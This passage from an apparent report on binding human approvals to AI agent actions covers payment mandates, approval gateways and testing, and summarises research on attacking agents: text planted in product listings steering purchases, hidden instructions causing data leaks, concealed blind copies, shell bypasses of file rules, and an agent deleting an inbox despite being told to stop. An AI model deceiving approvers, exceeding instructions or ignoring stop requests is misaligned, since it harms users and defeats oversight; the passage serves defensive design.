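| Has the shoes sent to the wrong address | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Chooses a shop that doesn't take returns | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The last two mistakes get through because AP2's standard limits on an order cover only the merchants and the goods. The order the merchant signs may include the delivery address and return terms, but no standard rule checks them against the shopper's wishes.

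The agent could also buy two pairs. Under PSD2, a provider may accept each authentication code only once. AP2 makes the agent's software responsible for not using an open mandate for a second order unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. The designers want ordinary code, rather than the language model, to enforce this. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. If the agent's software failed and nobody else checked, the shopper could pay almost €240 under a €120 limit. Requiring the credential provider to check would be safer, because the provider issues the payment tokens and doesn't depend on the agent's software.

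A spending ceiling works only if everyone reads the number in the same unit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the maximum for a single payment to be a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. It doesn't state the unit for a total budget, and the example of 1000.00 suggests dollars. If an agent wrote a €120 budget as 12000 and the verifier read the number as euros, the limit would rise to €12,000. This is easy to fix, and the specification should be corrected before people rely on these limits.

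### Mastercard, Visa and EMVCo

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a signed record of what a consumer authorised, designed to work with AP2 and other agent platforms and payment networks. According to The Paypers, when the consumer is present, the record confirms that they approved the cart and the purchase. In more autonomous purchases, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask the consumer for further confirmation. Verifiable Intent can therefore come close to dynamic linking when the consumer is present, but in more autonomous purchases it leaves the decision about further confirmation to the merchant, who has an interest in completing the sale. The specification is still a draft, version 0.1, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*.

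Mastercard also offers "agentic tokens", payment credentials with programmable controls on individual transactions. If a token enforced the €120 ceiling, the limit would hold even if the merchant failed to check it. The ceiling would restrict only the amount, so a €119 charge for the wrong shoes would still go through.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, addresses a different problem. *Introduction and Taxonomy*, an online overview of agent payments, reports that Visa stressed the need to distinguish legitimate agents from bots and fraudsters. Recognising an agent does not by itself meet any of the four requirements, because a legitimate agent can still order the wrong thing.

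EMVCo, the body behind 3-D Secure, wants to give payment firms a common record of the consumer's instructions. On 1 September 2026 it asked for feedback on a draft framework, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. The draft proposes "Intent Services", which would let firms register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after a payment. EMVCo has concentrated on instructions that last, such as recurring purchases and cumulative budgets.

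A common record could help banks enforce a cumulative budget. Suppose a shopper allows an agent €300 a month and gives it two cards from different banks. The agent spends €200 on each. Each bank sees a total below €300 and approves the payments, although the agent has spent €400. If both banks could check one running total, they could decline any payment that would take it over €300.

Such a record could also let an issuer see the consumer's limit. For dynamic linking, this would improve the check that a payment matches the consumer's approval, but it would not make the approval more specific. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* notes that nobody has to adopt the proposal yet. Later work may cover how to identify agents and mark the payments they make.

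### How researchers manipulated shopping agents

Mandates protect an order after someone has signed it, so researchers have concentrated on what happens before then. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi et al., 2026) tested an agent based on the first version of AP2 and found that text planted in product listings could change how the agent ranked products, and that a malicious user could make it reveal another customer's data. The demonstration was small, with ten trials of one task (buying basketball shoes) on one Google model.

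In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger set of tests, assuming an honest user and a dishonest merchant. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents specify by default or, in one case, the version due to replace them. They also designed a defence.

| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | With the proposed defence |
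|---|---|---|
| The agent requests another customer's payment details | 90% | Blocked |
| The cart doesn't match what the agent showed the user | 56% | Blocked |
| The agent chooses a dearer product than it otherwise would | 73.3% | The user must confirm any spending they did not authorise |

Manipulation towards a more expensive product is the hardest kind to prevent. It uses a factual claim, for example about stock, and contains no command that a model could learn to ignore. The resulting cart matches the shop's listing, so every signature and hash is correct. The method worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models tested and on Google's consumer assistant. One of two models from other companies was manipulated only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that training can help. But a shopper has no practical way to tell whether an agent uses a model that resists the method.

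The defence blocked the other two manipulations in the tests without stopping any legitimate purchases. It does this by matching each request for payment details to the session that made it, and each item in the cart to the listing the agent saw. To catch a more expensive product, though, it relies on asking the user about spending they haven't authorised, and Louck and colleagues note that a stated budget makes those questions unnecessary. A shopper who had signed "under €120" would therefore probably get no question about a €119 pair.

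AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop planted text from misleading a language model, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore relies on the merchant's signature to guarantee the offer and on the signed limits to bound the harm even if the agent chooses badly.

Signed limits protect reasonably well against large thefts. If the limits are in place and the instruction can be used only once, a manipulated agent can't spend €5,000 on shoes. They protect less well against merchants who take a little from many customers. If a merchant could move shoppers from an €80 pair to a €119 pair 73.3% of the time, as in the tests, it would gain about €29 in sales per targeted purchase (0.733 × €39) while staying within the limits.

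The answer also depends on whether somebody sets the limits. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none. This is less serious because the user is supposed to approve the finished order in this mode. But that protection depends on the user reading the screen and knowing that a cheaper pair was available, which the order doesn't show. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent does restrict the payees and the amount.

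*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond product listings and catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2. It scores each threat from 0 to 10 by averaging a standard severity score with a score for how much the agent's autonomy, tools and unpredictability worsen the threat. It then reduces the average by 3% because the attacks were demonstrations, not real incidents. Manipulating the information an agent receives before signing scored 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for the agent factors, which gives (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0.

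Eight threats reached that threshold in at least one of the five system designs considered. Reusing a mandate scored slightly lower, at 6.3 with a single agent. The score rose to 6.7 with several agents, because they could use the same approval at once. The scores are for systems with no further protections added, so they are better for deciding what to fix first than for predicting losses.

They also identified a problem with marketplaces. A shopper may approve a payment to a well-known marketplace while an unnamed seller supplies the goods and sets the price. Limiting the permitted merchants then gives little protection, because the marketplace passes the check whichever seller it chooses.

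These studies include no comparable figures from real purchases. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 and built their own test system, where they demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats. These results show that manipulation can work, but not how often merchants attempt it or how much money customers lose. It would be useful for pilots to report the share of agent purchases that customers return or dispute, compared with the share for purchases they make themselves at the same shops.

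### Who pays for shoes that nobody wanted

Suppose the shopper wanted shoes for a marathon and the agent bought fashion trainers for €119. The purchase still meets the instruction to buy shoes for under €120, and all the signatures are valid. In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts would prove this, which helps the merchant and the bank more than the shopper. AP2 leaves the rules on liability to others, such as the card networks.

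An agent can't be held responsible under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, so a person or a company must bear the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would protect a shopper whose agent spent €140, but it is much less clear that it would cover the trainers, because the agent obeyed every limit the shopper signed.

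Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." By signing a ceiling, the shopper accepted the risk of paying up to €120 for suitable shoes, but not necessarily the risk that the agent would misunderstand "suitable."

Who should pay depends more on what caused the mistake than on whether the mandate was valid. If the agent misread a clear request, its provider should pay, because only the provider can improve the agent. If a merchant's false claim misled the agent, the merchant should take the shoes back. A shopper who asked only for "shoes" has a weaker complaint. The bank never saw the request and could hardly have prevented the mistake, but that doesn't entitle it to refuse every claim involving an agent. California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents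 access their accounts, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports.

The shopper's rights may also depend on which card the agent selects in AP2, because credit and debit cards give US shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A shopper could use the limit on payment methods to restrict the agent to the card with the better protection.

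To decide who caused the mistake, an adjudicator would need to know what the shopper asked for. In the earlier version of AP2 that Louck and colleagues describe, the user signed an "Intent Mandate" that stated the goal in free text. The mandates in version 0.2 have no standard field for the shopper's own words. They contain the agent's translation of the request into products, shops and amounts, so if the agent misunderstood "running shoes", the signed record may contain only the misunderstanding. The agent's provider would probably have the original conversation, but it may also be the company the shopper is asking for a refund.

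## Binding approvals to agent actions other than payments

A bank transfer is an unusually easy action to bind an approval to. Most of what can go wrong involves the amount or the payee, and a bank can check both even though it did not write the order. Agents also send emails, delete files and run programs, and mistakes in these actions can do serious damage without any money leaving an account.

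### Six conditions that favour payments

Dynamic linking had six conditions in its favour, and other actions meet them only in part.

| Condition | Bank transfer | Email with an attachment | Deletion of stored data | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fields capture most of the harm | Yes, the amount and the payee | Partly; the harm may be deep in the attachment | Partly; it also matters whether a copy exists | No |
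| The fields have a fixed form | Yes | Yes for addresses; the file needs a hash | Yes, if the request lists exact items | Only the script's text |
| Someone other than the requester verifies | The bank | The mail service could | A cloud service could; on a laptop, often nobody does | Usually nobody |
| The display can be outside the requester's control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it shows code, not effects |
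| Losses can be counted | Yes, in euros | Seldom; a leak may go unnoticed | Partly, as lost files | Seldom |
| The law says who pays | Largely; deceived payers are the main gap | No comparable refund right | No comparable refund right | No comparable refund right |

Sending an email is the action most like a transfer, but the approver needs to see more than the two fields shown for a payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a simulation that compared an approval screen showing only a payee and an amount with one showing every detail of the agent's request. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short screen and 6% with the full one, because the short screen left out details such as an email's text or an extra recipient. The approver was a program that overlooked details at assumed rates, so the result is better evidence that the full screen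 helps than of how much it helps.

Independent verification is the feature most often missing from agent products. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten tools for building or running agents and could test binding in eight approval mechanisms. In four of the eight, other software could change the action after the person had approved it. The researchers judged that none of the ten tools produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

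Telling an agent to ask first is no substitute for binding approvals to its actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

A check also has to cover every way the agent can produce the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the product's rules covered its own file tools but not the shell, the program that runs typed commands. If the delete tool refused to remove a file, the agent could still remove it with a shell command.

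Of the same reports, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Among these, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable. These percentages cover only reported incidents. Nobody knows how many file operations agents carried out in total, so there is no equivalent of the fraud rate per €100,000 paid.

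Bank customers can claim a refund for an unauthorised payment. Someone whose agent sends a confidential file to a stranger has no similar right, and a refund would not undo the disclosure. Prevention therefore matters more for such actions than for payments, although it is harder.

### From a tool call to a bound approval

Kodathala and colleagues built a system that applies dynamic linking to agents. A gateway on a computer the agent can't control receives each tool call. If the call needs approval, the gateway waits for the user to approve it on their phone. The procedure below follows that design and extends it to references such as file names and mailing lists.

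1. Choose every field that can change the effect. For an email, this includes blind copies and attachments. The gateway should refuse a call with a field it doesn't recognise.
2. Replace references with fixed values. A mailing list becomes the addresses on it, and a file name becomes a hash of the file's contents.
3. Write the values in one canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text.
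4. Hash that text, with the kind of action included.
5. Build the display from the same values, not from the agent's description of them.
6. Have the person sign the hash, an approval number and an expiry time on a device the agent does not control.
7. Accept the approval number only once, and only before it expires.
8. Make the service that carries out the action rebuild the hash from what it is about to do. If the two hashes differ, it refuses.
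9. Log the action, the display, the signature and the outcome where the agent can't alter them.

On a laptop, the gateway took a few milliseconds to process a request and about as long to verify a signature, so nearly all the time spent on an approval is the person's.

The separate device in step 6 has the weakest experimental support. In the tests, a trustworthy window on the agent's own computer protected almost exactly as well as a phone. But the attacker in the tests could never take over that computer's display, which is what the trojan did to the plumber's customer. A phone is worth the extra effort if the agent can control the screen or if someone may later need proof of the approval.

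### An email that gains a recipient

A sales manager asks an agent to send next year's prices to the company's dealers. The mailing list has 40 addresses. The agent writes the email, attaches a spreadsheet and submits it to the gateway for sending.

| Field | What the agent supplied | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Send email | SEND_EMAIL |
| Recipients | The "dealers" list | 40 addresses, in lower case and alphabetical order |
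| Copies and blind copies | None | Two empty lists |
| Subject and text | As written | As written |
| Attachment | prices.xlsx | The file's name and the hash of its contents |
| Validity | Nothing | Approval number 5081, one use, until 14:35 |

The gateway hashes the action, producing a value that begins with, say, 8f3a. The manager's phone shows the email's subject, attachment and 40 recipients, and the manager approves with a fingerprint.

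Two minutes later, someone adds a forty-first address to the list. Before sending the email, the gateway rebuilds the action with all 41 addresses and gets a hash beginning d20c. This doesn't match the hash the manager signed, so the gateway blocks the email.

If the approval had covered only the list's name, all 41 people would have received the prices and every signature would have been valid. The gateway must also send the email to the individual addresses, because if it passed the list's name to the mail server, the server could look up the members again after the check.

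Kodathala and colleagues' gateway executes the stored version of the approved call and refuses if the agent submits different details. But if the company removed a dealer from the mailing list after approval because the dealer's contract had ended, the email would still go to all 40 original addresses. Looking up the list again and refusing to send if it has changed is safer, though this also stops the email when the change is harmless.

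The next approval screen should highlight what changed, because the manager is unlikely to compare 41 addresses with the 40 they saw earlier. "One recipient added since your last approval", followed by the address, takes a few seconds to read. The manager can then approve again if the address belongs to a new dealer, or prevent a leak by refusing if it belongs to a competitor.

The check does not establish who owns any of the addresses, just as a payment code does not identify the person behind an account number. It also does not show the manager what is in the spreadsheet. If a hidden sheet lists the company's profit margins, the hash guarantees that the dealers receive that exact file, including the margins.

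### Why the agent shouldn't write the request

Kodathala and colleagues showed why step 5 matters with a smaller email. A user asked an agent to send a report to their boss. The agent prepared the email, added a blind copy to an outsider, and described the action truthfully except for the copy. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a screen built from the actual call.

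Across 23 such attacks, the models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the full details. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the details, compared with none when they saw only the description. Most of those refusals happened because the experiment used placeholder text, such as "report placeholder", for the contents of messages. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%.

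Language models don't get bored as people do, but the result doesn't depend on attention alone. Nothing in the agent's description would have revealed the blind copy to even the most careful reader.

Showing the agent's explanation alongside the true details can undo the benefit of showing those details. For a simulated approver that always believed the agent, attacks succeeded 54% of the time whether or not the true details were on the screen. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. The language models that acted as approvers read the true details and were not misled by the explanation. Nobody has yet tested whether people behave more like the simulated approver or the language models, so it is safer to hide the explanation until the user asks for it.

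### What existing standards supply

Designers can reuse existing protocols for parts of the procedure. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a structured field in which an application can specify in detail what it wants permission to do. With OpenID's backchannel authentication, which Fernandez and co-authors specify, an application contacts the user's login provider directly, so the user can approve on a phone without using the device that started the request. A passkey can sign the hash of the approved terms in place of its usual random challenge, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) points out that this needs no change to the device that holds the passkey.

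Combining them still leaves gaps. The OAuth standard provides no common way to describe the types of detail that a service accepts (Zehavi, 2026), so a gateway and a mail service would have to agree on their own format. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi's draft, proposes one way to publish these descriptions.

With backchannel authentication, the message on the phone may be free text. A ConnectID profile (2026) requires a readable statement of purpose and sets a default expiry of 300 seconds. The time limit fits step 7, but a statement of purpose need not list the recipients. Kodathala and colleagues write that backchannel authentication combined with the OAuth field produces an access token, not the user's signature over the details. The requesting system also supplies those details, so a compromised system could misstate them.

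A passkey produces a signature, but the phone doesn't display the challenge it signs. The user sees only what the approval page shows, so the gateway, not the agent, must serve that page. As with card payments, a dedicated format would be better than reusing the challenge field.

### How often people simply approve

A signature doesn't show that anyone considered the action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before many commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

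Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which it had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

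Anthropic used these figures to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. People may be more careful at their own computers, but even if they refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 agent users, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

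People check some requests more carefully than others. In the larger survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they disagree about how to do the work, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that people will think about an occasional decision they understand. It therefore makes sense to ask for fewer approvals and focus the user's attention on actions that are hard to reverse.

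### When a script's text hides its effect

Zhong and colleagues point out that a developer who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever setup.py contains. Hashing the file prevents anyone from replacing it after the approval, but most people can't predict what a program will do by reading it. The program may also download more code when it runs, so the same file can have different effects at different times.

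Sometimes the action doesn't exist when the person gives the instruction. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) contrasts two programming tasks. In one, the developer has already reviewed an exact code change and asks the agent only to apply it, so the system can hash the change beforehand. In the other, the developer asks the agent to find and fix a bug, so there is nothing to hash until the agent has written the fix. As with the €462 flight, the person can give a bound approval only once the agent has finished choosing.

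A good way to deal with both problems is to run the script without making its changes permanent. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the script would add, alter, rename or delete, and can discard all the changes. An approval could then cover a hash of that list and of the new files' contents, which are as fixed as the details of an email.

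The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent judged the harmful changes appropriate, but they remained on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted users less.

YoloFS prompts the user before a program opens a sensitive file, whichever command tries to open it, because holding back changes doesn't stop a script from reading a password and sending it to a stranger. YoloFS doesn't hold back emails, purchases or changes on other companies' servers. A script that can do those things needs a gateway for each, or no network connection.

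### When the world changes after the approval

A payee's account number normally identifies the same account a minute after the approval, but a folder's contents can change while its name stays the same. For example, at 14:00 a user approves the deletion of a folder called "drafts-2024", which contains 312 files. At 14:02 a colleague saves the only copy of a signed contract there. If the approval covers only the folder's name, it also covers deleting the contract.

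The approval should instead list the 312 files with a hash or version number for each. The storage service can then refuse the deletion if the folder's contents have changed, or delete only those 312 versions. The service has to compare them as part of the deletion, because a check even a second earlier leaves time for another change.

An exact list can also expose a misunderstanding. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent searched the shared server and issued a command to delete branches that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A screen listing each branch and its location would have given the user a chance to notice any misunderstanding before approving the command.

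Security researchers call this kind of gap *time of check to time of use*. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in agents using 66 realistic tasks. Three countermeasures together, including monitoring for changed data, reduced the vulnerabilities in the agents' executed actions from 12% to 8%. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites a study of the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where pages could change between an agent's plan and its action.

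An approval cannot be tied to every relevant fact. A user may agree to delete files because a backup exists, and the backup may fail before the deletion. If the system checked everything that could matter, approvals on a busy server would expire almost at once, because something is always changing. The designer has to decide which changes would make a reasonable person reconsider. Losing the backup is one such change, since it would make the deletion permanent.

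### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name looks ordinary. An approval bound to that file and recipient would ensure that the auditor receives report.csv unaltered, including the raw invoices the user wanted to withhold.

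Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
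| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The second screen is equivalent to showing a payer the amount and the payee. It helped, but people still approved more than 40% of the harmful requests. They also needed to see where the file came from and what they had originally asked for.

The last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. This design seems the most useful, but the evidence that it works better than showing the full history is weak. After adjustment, the share of harmful requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full history, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the problem passed through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

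The statement also depends on software that tracks which files were used to make others. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions as well as report them, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the software misses a connection, the approval screen looks reassuring, and the person is unlikely to find the problem alone.

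### Which payment remedies carry over

Cumulative limits like those on small payments also work for agents when the harm can be added up. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues requires new approval once a user's agents have carried out five consequential actions, or spent $200, within ten minutes. In simulations, every attempt to avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones succeeded without this cap and failed with it.

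A daily cap on exported customer records would work in the same way, but it would not have stopped the single email to the auditor, because one file was enough to cause the harm.

Batch approval works well for deletions. A single screen could show "312 files, 4.1 gigabytes, 2 without a backup", which is more informative than 312 prompts. As with payroll files, the hash must cover every item, not only the total.

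A limit on failed attempts stops criminals guessing payment codes, but it doesn't stop an agent from asking repeatedly until a tired user agrees. Kodathala and colleagues could check seven of the tools they audited for a limit on approval requests, and none had one. Their own gateway allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, these limits cut the success rate of repeated asking from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

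Payment providers lose an exemption when their fraud rate stays too high. Similarly, a company could let its agents email colleagues without approval as long as no more than one email in 10,000 caused an incident. At 20,000 emails a quarter, that allows two incidents, so the company would require approval again after a quarter with five.

The company should improve on the payment rule by calculating the rate from the exempt emails alone, rather than using an overall rate as payment providers do, and by not granting the exemption too early. An agent with a true rate of one incident per 10,000 emails has about a 37% chance of sending its first 10,000 without an incident. The company would need to see about 30,000 incident-free emails to be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit.

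Rules that let an agent run certain commands without asking are a more worrying counterpart to lists of trusted payees. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written such rules by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Kodathala and colleagues keep standing permissions narrower by always fixing the recipients, accounts and file paths. The user can leave open only an amount below a ceiling and text of limited length.

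Asking users to write their own rules may not help. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deleting things or spending money.

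The people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than those who approved each action, by 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked. Payment law does not leave the payer to set the main limits, and an agent's developer or employer should likewise set some firm prohibitions in advance.

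### Testing a bound approval

The mechanical tests take little effort to run, and a developer can automate them to run after every change to the software. The tests for the email to the dealers would look like this.

| What the tester does after the approval | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Adds an address to the recipients, copies or blind copies | Refuse |
| Changes one price in the spreadsheet but keeps its name | Refuse |
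| Changes one word of the text | Refuse |
| Adds a field the gateway doesn't know | Refuse |
| Submits the same approval twice | Send one email |
| Restores the agent to a saved earlier state and submits again | Send no second email |
| Waits until the approval has expired | Refuse |
| Lists the same 40 addresses in a different order | Send |

Restoring a saved state can let the same approval work twice, a risk that is easy to overlook. This happened in five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, because restoring the state erased the record that the approval had been used. The gateway must keep that record where the agent's software cannot roll it back.

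A tester should repeat the attempts through every other route the agent has, such as the shell or a second mail account. A separate test should check that two actions with different effects never produce the same screen, even if one contains invisible characters or a very long line that pushes the important part out of view.

Testing whether people understand the display takes more effort. A developer can use Anthropic's method and insert one harmful request into an ordinary session, early for some people and after 50 prompts for others. Someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score if only refusals were counted, so Hossain and colleagues also measured how many harmless requests people approved, and tested their comprehension separately. For the dealers' email, a good comprehension question would be "Who will be able to see these prices?"

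The number of testers matters too. If 80 of 100 people catch the harmful request, the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to reject a bad screen but not to choose between two similar ones.

After release, the developer should count incidents separately for each class of action, along with the number of times agents performed it. Ten wrongly deleted files in 1,000 deletions is a much higher error rate than ten in a million. Since few of these losses can be measured in money, the developer also needs a measure of severity. Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions from 0, for harm the user could easily undo, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

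Among those flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automated review. The sessions were not a random sample, and users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, so automated review may not have caused the lower rate. A company could test this by randomly assigning similar tasks to the two methods and counting the incidents in each.
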